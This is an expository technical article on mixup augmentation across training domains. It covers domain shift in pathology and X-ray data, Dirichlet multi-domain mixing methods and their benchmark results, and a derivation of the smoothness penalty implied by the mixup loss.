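# Mixup Between Training Domains: How Interpolation Smooths Predictions and When It Helps Under Domain Shift

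## Domains, domain shift and the mixup recipe

Mixup trains machine-learning models on weighted averages of examples and of their labels. It was introduced in 2017 as a general aid to classification. From about 2020, researchers also used it to blend examples from different sources, such as different hospitals or image styles, hoping that the model would perform better on data from a source not seen in training. Whether it does, and why, depends a good deal on how the new source differs from the old ones.

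### Three hospitals and a fourth

Suppose a team trains a classifier on small image patches of lymph-node tissue from three hospitals to output the probability that a patch contains tumour, then installs it at a fourth hospital. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, includes this task, built from breast-cancer slides. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the task's dataset has 302,436 training patches from three hospitals and 85,054 test patches from a different one.

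A domain is a group of data collected under one set of conditions. Each hospital here is a domain, and an image style (photograph, sketch) or a year can be one too. Domain shift occurs when the test data come from a domain absent from training. Tissue slides from a new hospital may differ in patient population or scanner, but Koh and colleagues point to staining, the dyeing of tissue before microscopy, as the main source of variation.

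Let P₁, P₂ and P₃ be the distributions of images and labels at the three training hospitals. The training data follow the mixture q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + q₃P₃, where each q is a hospital's share of the data. Under domain shift, the test data follow P₄, the distribution at a new hospital that has no share in the mixture. Under subpopulation shift, the test data come from the same three hospitals and only the shares change. For example, the third hospital might supply 5% of the training patches and half of the test patches. A model can do well on average and still fail on the small hospital's patches, so researchers usually score models on their worst group in this case. Some problems combine both shifts. One WILDS task tests models on satellite images from later years than the training set, which is domain shift. It also scores each model on its worst region, which is subpopulation shift because every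 region appears in training.

Label shift, a change in class proportions, can be large. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected chest X-rays from three American institutions and found pneumonia in 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. The tissue benchmark has no label shift by design, because its training and test sets each contain equal numbers of tumour and normal patches.

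When class proportions differ across the training hospitals, a classifier can also learn a spurious correlation, an association between label and domain that holds in training but not at test time. If one hospital sends mostly malignant tissue and another mostly benign, a classifier can score well by recognising the stain and ignoring the cells. Zech and colleagues showed that their networks could have used this kind of shortcut, because they could identify the hospital system from the X-ray alone in more than 99.9% of cases. Ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so guessing scores 0.5. A network trained on data from both sources reached 0.931 on new patients from the same two sources and 0.815 on patients in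 Indiana.

That drop could have had many causes, so the team ran an experiment with cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each training site. They held the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the sites. When both sites had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the training sites. When one site's rate was ten times the other's, its score rose at the training sites but not in Indiana.

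Newer and larger models are still sensitive to domain shift. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten foundation models for tissue slides, which are large networks pretrained on big collections of data and then adapted to particular tasks. A simple classifier using one model's internal features identified the source hospital, out of five, with 99.3% accuracy. Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026), in *From Adults to Children*, adapted eight chest X-ray models, six of them foundation models, using data from adult patients only. Average AUC fell from about 92% on adults to about 78% on children.

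The team's options for the fourth hospital depend on what data it has from there. In domain generalisation, it has several source domains and no data from the test domain. In domain adaptation, it also has unlabelled test-domain data, such as a few hundred slides that no pathologist has read. *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology* (Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. Generalisation is the harder problem. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) notes that it requires assuming something stays the same between the training domains and the unseen one, and methods differ in what they assume that is.

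### From ordinary training to mixup

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Ideally one would minimise the model's expected loss over the true distribution of images and labels, but nobody knows that distribution. ERM substitutes the average over the n examples at hand:

R(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ an input, yᵢ its label, and ℓ a loss that grows as the prediction gets further from the label. For the hospitals, ERM means pooling all the patches and minimising this average. It is the baseline that more sophisticated methods need to outperform.

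Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, objected that ERM constrains f only at those n points. A large network can memorise them and behave erratically everywhere else. Their remedy is a form of vicinal risk minimisation, an idea from 2000 in which one trains on points from a neighbourhood, or vicinity, around each example. Earlier vicinities were small clouds of random noise, and every point in the cloud kept the original label. In mixup the vicinity runs along the straight lines from one example to the others, and the label changes along the way:

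x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

The labels are one-hot vectors, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The mixing weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and each draw comes from the Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric around one half. (With more than two examples to mix, the Dirichlet distribution takes its place.) The single number α sets how strongly the examples blend, as its effect on the draws makes plain:

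| α | Share of draws with λ below 0.1 or above 0.9 | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | nearly all | real examples, as in ERM |
| 0.2 | about 67% | mostly faint blends |
| 1 | 20% | every proportion equally often |
| 2 | about 6% | mostly substantial blends |
| very large | almost none | half-and-half averages only |

On ImageNet (1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes), Zhang and colleagues found that α values from 0.1 to 0.4 beat ERM, while large values made the network underfit, which raised its error on the real training images. The best setting depends on the task. On the smaller CIFAR-10 set, a network could reach very low training error even when trained only on half-and-half averages. In *Heterogeneous Domain Generalization via Domain Mixup*, Wang, Li and Kot (2020) saw a similar pattern when mixing across domains, with accuracy rising and then falling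 as α increased.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Take a patch from hospital A that contains tumour and describe it, crudely, by its average red, green and blue: (0.80, 0.30, 0.50). Take a normal patch from hospital B with averages (0.40, 0.50, 0.70). Write the labels in the order tumour, normal, so that A's is (1, 0) and B's is (0, 1). Suppose the draw gives λ = 0.7. Then

x̃ = 0.7 × (0.80, 0.30, 0.50) + 0.3 × (0.40, 0.50, 0.70) = (0.68, 0.36, 0.56)

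ỹ = 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3)

For this mixed patch, the usual cross-entropy loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model predicts a 70% probability of tumour. A more confident prediction of 95% raises the loss to 0.93.

### Why straight lines might help between domains

Training on mixtures of many pairs, with many values of λ, pushes the model towards predictions that change linearly between training points. Seven tenths of the way from the normal patch to the tumour patch, the tumour probability should be about 0.7. Zhang and colleagues compared networks trained with and without mixup at points between CIFAR-10 images. The mixup network less often predicted a class that belonged to neither parent image, and its output was less sensitive to small changes in the input. Mathematically, the mixup loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus a smoothness penalty on the model's derivatives.

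Mixup might help at the fourth hospital if its stain is a shade between those of hospitals A and B. ERM does not constrain the model in that region, so its predictions there could be almost anything, whereas mixup trains the model there. For example, if a patch from A and a patch from B both contain tumour, their mixed label is (1, 0) for every λ, so the model learns that moving from one hospital's colours to the other's should not change its prediction.

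Mixup has two limitations that call for caution. First, it produces only points in the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of the training points, so it cannot produce a stain darker than any in training. Second, averaging two patches pixel by pixel gives an intermediate colour, but it also overlays the two pieces of tissue like a double exposure, and no laboratory produces slides like that.

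### Mixing hidden features

The second worry is one reason to mix somewhere other than in the pixels. *Manifold Mixup* (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) mixes hidden features, the lists of numbers that a network computes between image and prediction. Each training step picks a layer at random from an allowed set, runs two batches of examples through the network up to that layer, and blends their features and labels with the same λ. The rest of the network then processes the blended features, and the resulting loss updates all the weights, including those below the chosen layer. If the allowed set contains only the input, this is ordinary mixup. The argument for mixing deeper is that later layers encode more abstract properties, so a point halfway between two feature vectors is more likely to be meaningful than a point halfway between two images.

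Early evidence on blending hidden features instead of images was mixed. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues blended at one fixed layer and got 4.44% and 4.56% error for the first two layers, compared with 4.24% for blended images. The three deeper layers did no better than about 5.4%, close to plain ERM at 5.53%. Verma and colleagues used the same type of network but chose a random layer at each step, and got 2.95% error, compared with 3.82% for blended images. The random choice of layer may account for the difference, though the two groups also used different values of α and had unequal baselines. *Domain Generalization with MixStyle* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a related method that blends only summary statistics of the early features, on the view that these carry an image's style.

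### Choosing partners, and the first uses across domains

Neither recipe specifies which examples to pair. Vanilla mixup draws the partner at random. Other versions draw it from the same domain or always from a different one, which is called cross-domain mixup, and selective rules may also add a condition on the class. Vanilla mixup can already produce many cross-domain pairs. With three hospitals of equal size, a random partner comes from another hospital about 67% of the time, and switching to cross-domain mixup raises that share to 100%.

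The first cross-domain versions were for domain adaptation, where the test domain has images but no labels to average. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Domain Adaptation with Domain Mixup*, mixed the domain labels instead. They blended images from the two domains and trained a second network, which distinguishes the domains, to output λ. They set α to 2 because small values left the space between the domains largely unexplored. Yan, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Improve Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Mixup Training*, used the classifier's predictions as labels for the test domain. They warned that linear predictions are much harder to enforce when the domains are far apart, so they added a loss term that pulls the features of a mixed image towards the mixture of the two images' features.

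Their results also suggest where the gain comes from. On one pair of object-recognition datasets, an existing adaptation method had an accuracy of 63.4%. Adding mixing within each domain raised it to 75.7%, then mixing across domains raised it to 79.2%, and the feature term raised it to 81.6%. Two thirds of the improvement came with within-domain mixing, but the team added the components in one fixed order, and a different order might divide the credit differently. Wu, Inkpen and El-Roby (2020), in *Dual Mixup Regularized Learning for Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, mixed only within domains.

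Mixup was next applied to domain generalisation, where the recipe works directly because every source domain has labels. Mancini, Akata and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Recognizing Unseen Categories in Unseen Domains*, knew of no earlier method that used mixup for this purpose. For each image, they draw one partner from the same domain and one from another, then randomly choose which one to blend in. They aim to imitate unseen domains during training, and they make the blends harder as training proceeds. In the same month, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included cross-domain mixup among the nine methods in DomainBed, their test suite for domain generalisation.

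### Four kinds of evidence

The evidence for and against mixing domains is of four kinds. Theorems establish what mixup must do under certain assumptions, but not whether real hospitals satisfy them. Controlled experiments change one ingredient at a time, such as the rule for choosing partners, and can show which one causes a gain. Large standardised benchmarks show whether mixup beats ERM when every method gets the same data, network and tuning effort. Measurements on trained models test the proposed mechanism, showing whether predictions are smoother between domains and whether smoother models do better on a new domain.

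## Mixing several domains at once with Dirichlet weights

With three or more source domains, mixup can blend one example from each domain, using a separate weight for each. Researchers usually draw these weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution used for mixing two examples to any number of examples.

### What pairs leave out

In *Open Domain Generalization with Domain-Augmented Meta-Learning*, Shu, Cao and colleagues (2021) proposed Dir-mixup, which mixes one example from every source domain. They argued that if patches from hospitals A, B and C are the corners of a triangle, a weighted average of any two lies on an edge for every value of λ, so reaching a point inside the triangle requires mixing all three.

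The interior matters because a model can behave well on the edges and still behave badly inside. Suppose all three patches contain normal tissue, so the tumour probability should be 0 everywhere in the triangle. Let a, b and c be the shares of the three patches in a mixture, and suppose a model predicts a tumour probability of 27abc. On every edge one of the shares is zero, so the prediction is correct and pairwise mixup has nothing to correct. At the centre each share is one third, and the model predicts a tumour probability of 1.

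A real network is unlikely to go that wrong. Each hospital's patches also form a cloud rather than a single point, so if stains vary a lot from slide to slide, some lines between A and B will pass near the middle of the triangle anyway. The gap should be widest when the domains are compact and far apart. Three-way mixing fills the triangle but, like any mixup, can't produce points outside it.

Shu and colleagues also made a practical argument for Dirichlet mixing, which combines every domain at once. Pairwise mixing has to generate blends for every pair of domains, and the number of pairs grows from three with three domains to fifteen with six.

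### The Dirichlet distribution

For three domains, the Dirichlet distribution has three positive parameters α₁, α₂ and α₃. It gives the weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, which are non-negative and sum to one, the probability density

p(λ₁, λ₂, λ₃) = C · λ₁^(α₁−1) · λ₂^(α₂−1) · λ₃^(α₃−1)

The constant C makes the total probability equal one. Each further domain adds another factor of the same form. When every α equals 1, the exponents are zero, so all points in the triangle are equally likely. When every α is below 1, the density rises towards the edges and corners. When every α is above 1, it peaks inside the triangle and falls to zero at the edges.

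Write α₀ for the sum of all the parameters. The weight of domain s then has

mean = αₛ / α₀

variance = αₛ(α₀ − αₛ) / (α₀²(α₀ + 1))

The ratios between the parameters set the average mixture, and their sum sets how far individual draws scatter around it. Doubling every α leaves the means unchanged and shrinks the variances, which also affect the strength of the smoothness penalty in the mixup loss. The weights can be drawn by sampling a gamma-distributed number with shape αₛ for each domain, then dividing each number by their total.

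With only two domains, λ₂ is 1 − λ₁ and the density becomes C · λ₁^(α₁−1) · (1 − λ₁)^(α₂−1), which is the Beta(α₁, α₂) density. Setting α₁ = α₂ = α gives ordinary mixup. With more domains, any single weight λₛ still follows a Beta distribution, Beta(αₛ, α₀ − αₛ), because we can treat all the other domains as one.

Three settings show what the parameters do.

| (α₁, α₂, α₃) | Average weights | Standard deviation of λ₁ | Draws in which one weight exceeds 0.9 |
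|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | one third each | 0.24 | 3% |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | one third each | 0.37 | 45% |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.35 | 38% |

The settings (1, 1, 1) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) have the same average weights but produce very different training data. With (1, 1, 1), most mixtures contain a substantial share of at least two domains. With (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), nearly half are one real example with a trace of the others. The setting (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) also gives many nearly pure examples, but about four in five of those come from domain 1.

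The same α also produces heavier blending with three domains than with two. At α = 1, the share of nearly pure draws falls from 20% with pairs to 3% with triples, so a team that switches from pairs to triples should probably tune α again.

To see the arithmetic, return to the tumour patch from hospital A and the normal patch from hospital B. Add a tumour patch from hospital C with average colour (0.60, 0.40, 0.80), and suppose the draw gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then

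x̃ = 0.5 × (0.80, 0.30, 0.50) + 0.3 × (0.40, 0.50, 0.70) + 0.2 × (0.60, 0.40, 0.80) = (0.64, 0.38, 0.62)

ỹ = 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) + 0.2 × (1, 0) = (0.7, 0.3)

The label adds up by class and ignores the hospital. A and C both contribute tumour tissue, so their weights combine to 0.7.

### Dir-mixup inside DAML

Shu and colleagues designed Dir-mixup for open domain generalisation, a harder problem than the one the hospitals face. The source domains contain different classes, and the unseen domain may contain classes that no source domain has. The model should recognise the known classes and label everything else "unknown".

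They built one such test from PACS, a dataset of seven object classes in four styles (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch). One source domain has only dogs, elephants and guitars, another has dogs, giraffes and horses, and the third has elephants, giraffes and houses. The unseen style contains all six of these classes plus people, which the model should mark as unknown.

In this setting, mixing across domains also lets a network that specialises in one domain train on classes from the others, at least in diluted form. For example, a blend of a guitar, a horse and a house with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has those weights as its label, so the network that specialises in the guitar's domain also trains on horses and houses.

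Dir-mixup is part of Domain-Augmented Meta-Learning (DAML), which trains a separate network for each source domain. Each network can output any class that occurs in any source domain. DAML uses meta-learning: in each training step, a network takes a trial step on one task, and the method checks whether that step also helps on another. One round of training for domain A's network goes as follows.

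1. Draw a batch of images from every source domain, and compute their features with network A.
2. Compute the meta-training loss, which has three parts. One is the ordinary loss on A's own images. Another is the loss on Dir-mixup features, with α = 0.6 for domain A and 0.2 for each other domain. The last is a loss on A's images with soft labels, which are class probabilities predicted by the other networks and averaged with random weights.
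3. Take a trial gradient step on this loss to get a temporary copy of network A.
4. Draw a new batch and compute the meta-objective, which is the temporary copy's loss on images from the other domains and on new Dir-mixup features. The α values are now 0.2 for domain A and 0.6 for each other domain.
5. Update the original network A using the gradients of both losses.

With three source domains, the change in α lowers A's average weight from 60% in meta-training to 14% in the meta-objective, where each other domain gets 43%. The network therefore trains mostly on its own domain at first, then has to handle mixtures made up mostly of the others. At test time, DAML runs the image through all the networks and averages their predictions with equal weight.

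Shu and colleagues chose these settings on held-out images from the source domains. When they varied α on one task, accuracy was fairly stable for values near 0.6 and 0.2 and dropped for values further away.

### The original results and the ablation

They ran DAML on standard PACS, where every domain has all seven classes, and on three open tests: open PACS, Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles, and a combination of several datasets. In the combined test, the sources were product photos from Amazon, a small set of natural photos and computer-rendered objects. The unseen domains were the clip art, paintings, sketches and photos in DomainNet. The figures are average accuracy, in per cent, on the known classes.

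| Test | ERM | Best competing method | DAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, same classes in every domain | 79.1 | 81.6 | 82.7 |
| PACS, open | 55.2 | 60.6 | 65.5 |
| Office-Home, open | 50.4 | 51.7 | 56.5 |
| Multiple datasets, open | 41.8 | 42.2 | 46.6 |

In the open tests, DAML also beat ERM by 5 to 7 points on the H-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on known classes and accuracy on unknown ones. A model must do well on both to get a high H-score. CuMix, the pairwise mixup method of Mancini and colleagues, was the best competitor except on open PACS.

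These results support DAML as a whole but don't show how much of the gain comes from the Dirichlet mixing. The evidence for that is an ablation on open Office-Home, in which Shu and colleagues removed or replaced one component at a time.

| Training method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ERM | 50.4 |
| Meta-learning alone | 53.6 |
| Meta-learning, soft labels and two-sample mixup | 55.1 |
| Dir-mixup and soft labels without meta-learning | 55.3 |
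| Meta-learning and Dir-mixup | 55.9 |
| Meta-learning, soft labels and Dir-mixup (full DAML) | 56.5 |

DAML leads ERM by about 6 points in total, and 3.2 of those points are present before any mixing. Those 3.2 points aren't purely due to meta-learning, because ERM trains one network while DAML trains three and averages them. In a separate experiment, the three domains shared the whole network except the final classifier, and accuracy was 54.8%, 1.6 points below full DAML.

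Soft labels and two-sample mixup together add another 1.5 points. Replacing two-sample mixup with Dir-mixup adds the final 1.4, a little under a quarter of the total. The Dirichlet step contributes at most that much in this experiment, and may contribute less, because the replacement made several changes at once. The two-sample version mixed arbitrary pairs, whereas Dir-mixup changed the number of examples mixed, guaranteed that they came from different domains, and tilted the weights towards or away from the network's own domain. A fairer control would have mixed cross-domain pairs with the same tilt, but the ablation doesn't include one.

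Adding Dir-mixup to meta-learning gives a larger gain of 2.3 points. However, that gain is over no mixing at all, and mixing only pairs of domains might produce much of it.

### A re-test against simpler methods

Noguchi and Shirakawa (2023), in *Simple Domain Generalization Methods are Strong Baselines for Open Domain Generalization*, repeated the three open tests with their own training setup. They compared DAML with ERM and nine existing domain generalisation methods, all with default settings and the same type of network, and ran everything three times. One of these methods was CORAL, which penalises differences between the feature covariances of different domains. They also added DAML's Dir-mixup to CORAL, and for that experiment they gave CORAL one network per source domain and averaged the predictions, as DAML does. The table again gives average accuracy, in per cent, on known classes.

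| Method | PACS | Office-Home | Multiple datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.7 | 53.2 | 45.1 |
| Two-sample mixup | 52.0 | 53.8 | 43.7 |
| CORAL, one network | 58.2 | 57.3 | 46.6 |
| CORAL, three networks | 59.5 | 58.2 | 48.4 |
| CORAL, three networks, with Dir-mixup | 68.3 | 57.4 | 46.6 |
| DAML | 67.5 | 56.7 | 46.4 |
| DAML without Dir-mixup | 66.5 | 57.3 | 46.5 |

On Office-Home and the multiple datasets, DAML's accuracy was almost the same as in the original experiments, but ERM scored about 3 points higher than before. DAML's lead over ERM shrank from 6.0 to 3.4 points on Office-Home and from 4.9 to 1.3 on the multiple datasets, where DAML's results had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across runs. CORAL matched DAML on both. DAML kept a large advantage only on PACS, where its lead over ERM grew to almost 18 points.

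Removing Dir-mixup from DAML barely changed accuracy, which fell by 1.0 point on PACS and rose by 0.7 on Office-Home and 0.2 on the multi-dataset benchmark. All three changes are within the variation between runs. On PACS this is partly because soft labels have a similar effect. DAML scored 64.9% with neither component, and adding either one back raised accuracy by 1.6 to 2.4 points.

The strongest result for Dir-mixup was a gain of 8.8 points on PACS when it was added to three-network CORAL. Adding soft labels instead gave a gain of 6.8 points, so most of the improvement does not depend on Dirichlet mixing. On the other two tests, adding Dir-mixup to CORAL lowered accuracy by 0.7 and 1.8 points but slightly raised the H-score.

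It isn't clear why PACS is different. Noguchi and Shirakawa suggest that data augmentation may be ineffective on the other two datasets. Supplying missing classes can't be the whole explanation, because Dir-mixup didn't help in the multiple-dataset test, where, as in open PACS, no class occurs in all three source domains.

Mixing also reduced performance on the source domains themselves. On PACS, adding Dir-mixup to three-network CORAL lowered its score from 97.5% to 93.0%. The drop was about the same size on the multiple datasets and about 1 point on Office-Home. A training epoch (one pass through the data) on Office-Home took 16 seconds for ERM, 18 for three-network CORAL with Dir-mixup and 33 for DAML.

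Both groups used ResNet-18, a small network pretrained on ImageNet, so these comparisons don't show whether mixing several domains helps the much larger pretrained models now common in pathology.

### Other ways to mix many examples

Three other schemes mix more than two examples at once. Wang and colleagues proposed MIX-ALL alongside their two-domain mixup. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (Venkataramanan, Kijak and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiMix, and *TreemapMix* (Bassam, Garbers and colleagues, 2026) used Dirichlet weights to lay out images side by side.

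| Scheme | What it mixes | How it draws the weights | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIX-ALL | Pixels of one image per source domain | Softmax of uniform random numbers | Features from six image datasets, applied to four new ones |
| MultiMix | Final features of all 128 images in a batch | Dirichlet, with α between 0.5 and 2 | CIFAR, ImageNet, object detection, open Office-Home |
| TreemapMix | Four or six images as tiles of one picture | Dirichlet, with α rising from 0.1 to 0.5 | ImageNet, CIFAR-100, object detection |

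MIX-ALL draws a uniform random number uₛ between 0 and β for each domain and gives that domain a weight proportional to e^uₛ. If β is 0, all the weights are equal. At β = 6, the value Wang and colleagues used, one image can weigh up to about 400 times as much as another, so one domain dominates many of the mixtures. Raising β is similar to lowering α in a Dirichlet distribution, although no weight can reach zero.

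Their test was also unusual because the new datasets had entirely new classes. They trained a network on six datasets, including photographs, traffic signs and handwritten characters, then froze its features and fitted a simple classifier to labelled images from each new dataset. To do the same, the team for the fourth hospital would need labelled slides from that hospital. Average accuracy was 40.3% with ordinary training, 43.0% with two-domain mixup and 44.3% with MIX-ALL. Most of the 1.3-point gain over two-domain mixup came from one dataset of images made from videos of human actions. On aircraft and textures, MIX-ALL did slightly worse than two-domain mixup. The average gain fell to about 0.7 points with a nearest-neighbour classifier.

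MultiMix mixes all 128 images in a batch at once, regardless of domain, just before the final classifier. It generates 1,000 mixtures per batch, each with its own weights. At α = 1, the largest of three Dirichlet weights averages 0.61, but the largest of 128 averages only about 0.04. Most mixtures therefore lie close to the batch average and hardly any resemble an individual image, whereas mixing images from three hospitals fills the space between them.

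Even so, raising the number of mixed examples from 2 to 128 improved accuracy by 1 to 1.8 points on CIFAR-100, which has no domain shift. Zhang and colleagues had found no further gain from mixing three or more images pixel by pixel. Venkataramanan and colleagues attribute the difference to where the mixing happens, since accuracy in their own experiments rose when they mixed deeper in the network.

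They also tested MultiMix on open Office-Home under DAML's settings. Its accuracy, averaged over the four unseen styles, was 57.0%, compared with the 56.5% that Shu and colleagues had reported for DAML. A version that mixes the features at each position in the image separately reached 57.9%. They suggest that the large number of mixtures explains the improvement, but they didn't run a pairwise version on this test, so the results can't show that mixing many examples caused the gain.

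TreemapMix resizes the images and tiles them into one picture, with areas proportional to the Dirichlet weights. Because it doesn't average pixels, it avoids the double-exposure effect of ordinary mixup. It makes as many pictures from each group as the group has images, rotating the images so that each occupies every tile once. Bassam and colleagues use the variance formula to show how α controls the labels. With four images, the standard deviation of a weight falls from 0.37 at α = 0.1 to 0.25 at α = 0.5, so pictures early in training, when α is lower, tend to have one dominant image, and later ones are more balanced.

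They compared two ways of using the areas as labels. One trains the network to match the area fractions as probabilities, as mixup does, and the other trains it only to rank the classes by area. The ranking version had the highest accuracy on ImageNet with all four of the main networks they trained, ahead of ordinary mixup by 0.9 to 1.8 points. The probability version was the best calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 1.0 to 2.3 points, compared with 7.5 to 8.7 for ordinary mixup.

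None of the datasets in the table tests TreemapMix on an unseen domain. The closest experiment to a domain shift uses a version of ImageNet in which some classes have 1,280 training images and others only 5. The ranking version still had the highest accuracy on this dataset, but the calibration advantage disappeared. With the smallest network, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 10.7 points for the probability version and 0.6 for a combination of mixup and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle of one image into another.

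## Mathematical analysis: the smoothness penalty inside the mixup loss

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, derived mixup's smoothness penalty by rewriting the mixup loss as the ordinary ERM loss plus three terms that contain the model's derivatives. The first step of the derivation removes the mixed labels exactly, and the second approximates the loss by expanding it around a real example.

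### Keeping one label instead of mixing two

Take the tumour classifier again. Let f(x) be the network's raw score for a patch x, which it converts to a tumour probability p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))). A positive score means a probability above one half. The label y is 1 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue, and the cross-entropy loss is

ℓ(f, y) = h(f) − y·f, with h(f) = log(1 + e^f)

The label appears only in the product y·f, so the loss is linear in the label. The same is true with more than two classes, where the network has one score per class. For a mixed label this gives

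ℓ(f, λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ) = λ·ℓ(f, yᵢ) + (1 − λ)·ℓ(f, yⱼ)

The loss on a blend of 70% tumour patch and 30% normal patch is therefore 0.7 times the loss for the label "tumour" plus 0.3 times the loss for the label "normal". Randomly labelling the whole blend "tumour" with probability 0.7 and "normal" otherwise gives the same loss on average.

Now suppose we know which label the coin kept. With Beta(α, α) weights, each patch keeps its label half the time. Blends with a large share of patch i keep label i more often, so knowing that the coin kept label i makes large values of λ more likely. Multiplying the original density by λ gives

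λ · λ^(α−1) · (1 − λ)^(α−1) = λ^α · (1 − λ)^(α−1)

which, up to a constant, is the density of Beta(α + 1, α). If the coin kept label j, the same argument holds with the roles swapped. Every pair occurs in both orders, so the two cases combine into one formula:

mixup loss = average over i, r and λ of ℓ(f(λxᵢ + (1 − λ)r), yᵢ), with λ drawn from Beta(α + 1, α)

Here r is a partner patch drawn at random from the training set. This step is exact. On average, mixup is the same as moving a real patch part of the way towards another patch and keeping the original label.

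### Expanding the loss around the kept patch

Write a = 1 − λ for the partner's weight and d = r − xᵢ for the difference between the two patches. The moved patch is xᵢ + a·d, and at a = 0 it is the real one. A second-order Taylor expansion in a gives

loss at a ≈ ordinary loss + a · (first derivative at 0) + ½a² · (second derivative at 0)

By the chain rule, the two derivatives are

first: (pᵢ − yᵢ) · (∇f(xᵢ)·d)

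second: pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) · (∇f(xᵢ)·d)² + (pᵢ − yᵢ) · dᵀ∇²f(xᵢ)d

The gradient ∇f(xᵢ) lists the slopes of the score in every input direction, so ∇f(xᵢ)·d is the rate at which the score changes on the way from xᵢ to r. The Hessian ∇²f(xᵢ) contains the second derivatives, which describe how the score curves. Averaging over examples, partners and weights gives three terms to add to the ordinary loss:

R₁ = E[a] · average of (pᵢ − yᵢ) · ∇f(xᵢ)·(r̄ − xᵢ)

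R₂ = ½E[a²] · average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) · (∇f(xᵢ)·d)²

R₃ = ½E[a²] · average of (pᵢ − yᵢ) · dᵀ∇²f(xᵢ)d

E[a] is the average partner weight, E[a²] is its mean square, and r̄ is the average training patch. The remainder of the expansion becomes negligible compared with a² as a shrinks.

R₂ is a smoothness penalty because it is never negative and grows with the square of the score's slope towards other patches. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the penalty is strongest for patches on which the model is undecided.

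R₁ multiplies the model's error on a patch by the slope of the score towards the average patch. A tumour patch with p = 0.9 has an error of −0.1. Its score usually falls towards the average patch, so the product is positive, and a steeper fall increases the penalty.

R₃ multiplies the error by the curvature. The term is lower when the score curves upwards around a tumour patch or downwards around a normal patch. It is zero when the error is zero, and also at almost every input to a ReLU network, because such a network is piecewise linear.

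### How strong the penalty is

The average partner weight is α/(2α + 1), and *MixupE* (Zou, Verma and colleagues, 2022) gives the same value. The mean square is half of that. For Beta(1, 1) the average is 1/3 and the mean square is 1/6. For Beta(0.2, 0.2) they are 1/7 and 1/14. Raising α from 0.2 to 1 therefore multiplies all three terms by 7/3. Raising it further can increase them by at most another 50%, because the average cannot exceed 1/2 and the mean square cannot exceed 1/4, the values for half-and-half blends. As α approaches 0, all three terms vanish.

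Suppose a tumour patch from hospital A has a score of +2, a normal patch from hospital B has a score of −2, and the score falls in a straight line between them. The model gives the correct class 88% probability on both patches, and the ordinary loss is 0.127. When α = 1 and the two patches are always mixed with each other, R₁ adds 0.159 and R₂ adds 0.140. R₃ is zero because a straight line has no curvature. The total is 0.426, and most of it comes from the slope between the patches.

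### Partners from another domain

Zhang, Deng and colleagues assume that partners come from the whole training set. In *k-Mixup Regularization for Deep Learning via Optimal Transport*, Greenewald, Gu and colleagues (2021) proved a version in which each example has its own distribution of partners. They draw two batches and match them so that the total squared distance between partners is as small as possible. The same three terms appear, but the average is now over the partners that a given example gets. The case where all partners come from another hospital can be calculated from these results.

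Let domain s have mean μₛ and covariance matrix Σₛ, let domain t have μₜ and Σₜ, and let δ = μₜ − μₛ be the gap between the means. For a patch from s and an independent partner from t,

average of d·dᵀ = Σₛ + Σₜ + δδᵀ

If the slope g = ∇f and the factor p(1 − p) are roughly constant across the two domains, R₂ becomes

R₂ ≈ ½E[a²] · p(1 − p) · gᵀ(Σₛ + Σₜ + δδᵀ)g

The matrix sets how heavily the loss penalises a slope in each direction. Suppose both hospitals' patches have variance 1 in every direction, and their means differ by 4 along one axis, which we call stain colour.

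| Where the partner comes from | Weight on slope along stain colour | Weight on slope in any other direction |
|---|---|---|
| Same hospital | 2 | 2 |
| Either hospital, with equal probability | 10 | 2 |
| The other hospital | 18 | 2 |

Mixing cross-domain pairs penalises a slope along stain colour nine times as heavily as an equal slope in any other direction. The extra penalty grows with the square of the gap between domains, so doubling the gap from 4 to 8 raises the weight from 18 to 66. Vanilla mixup already has much of this effect when the domains are of similar size.

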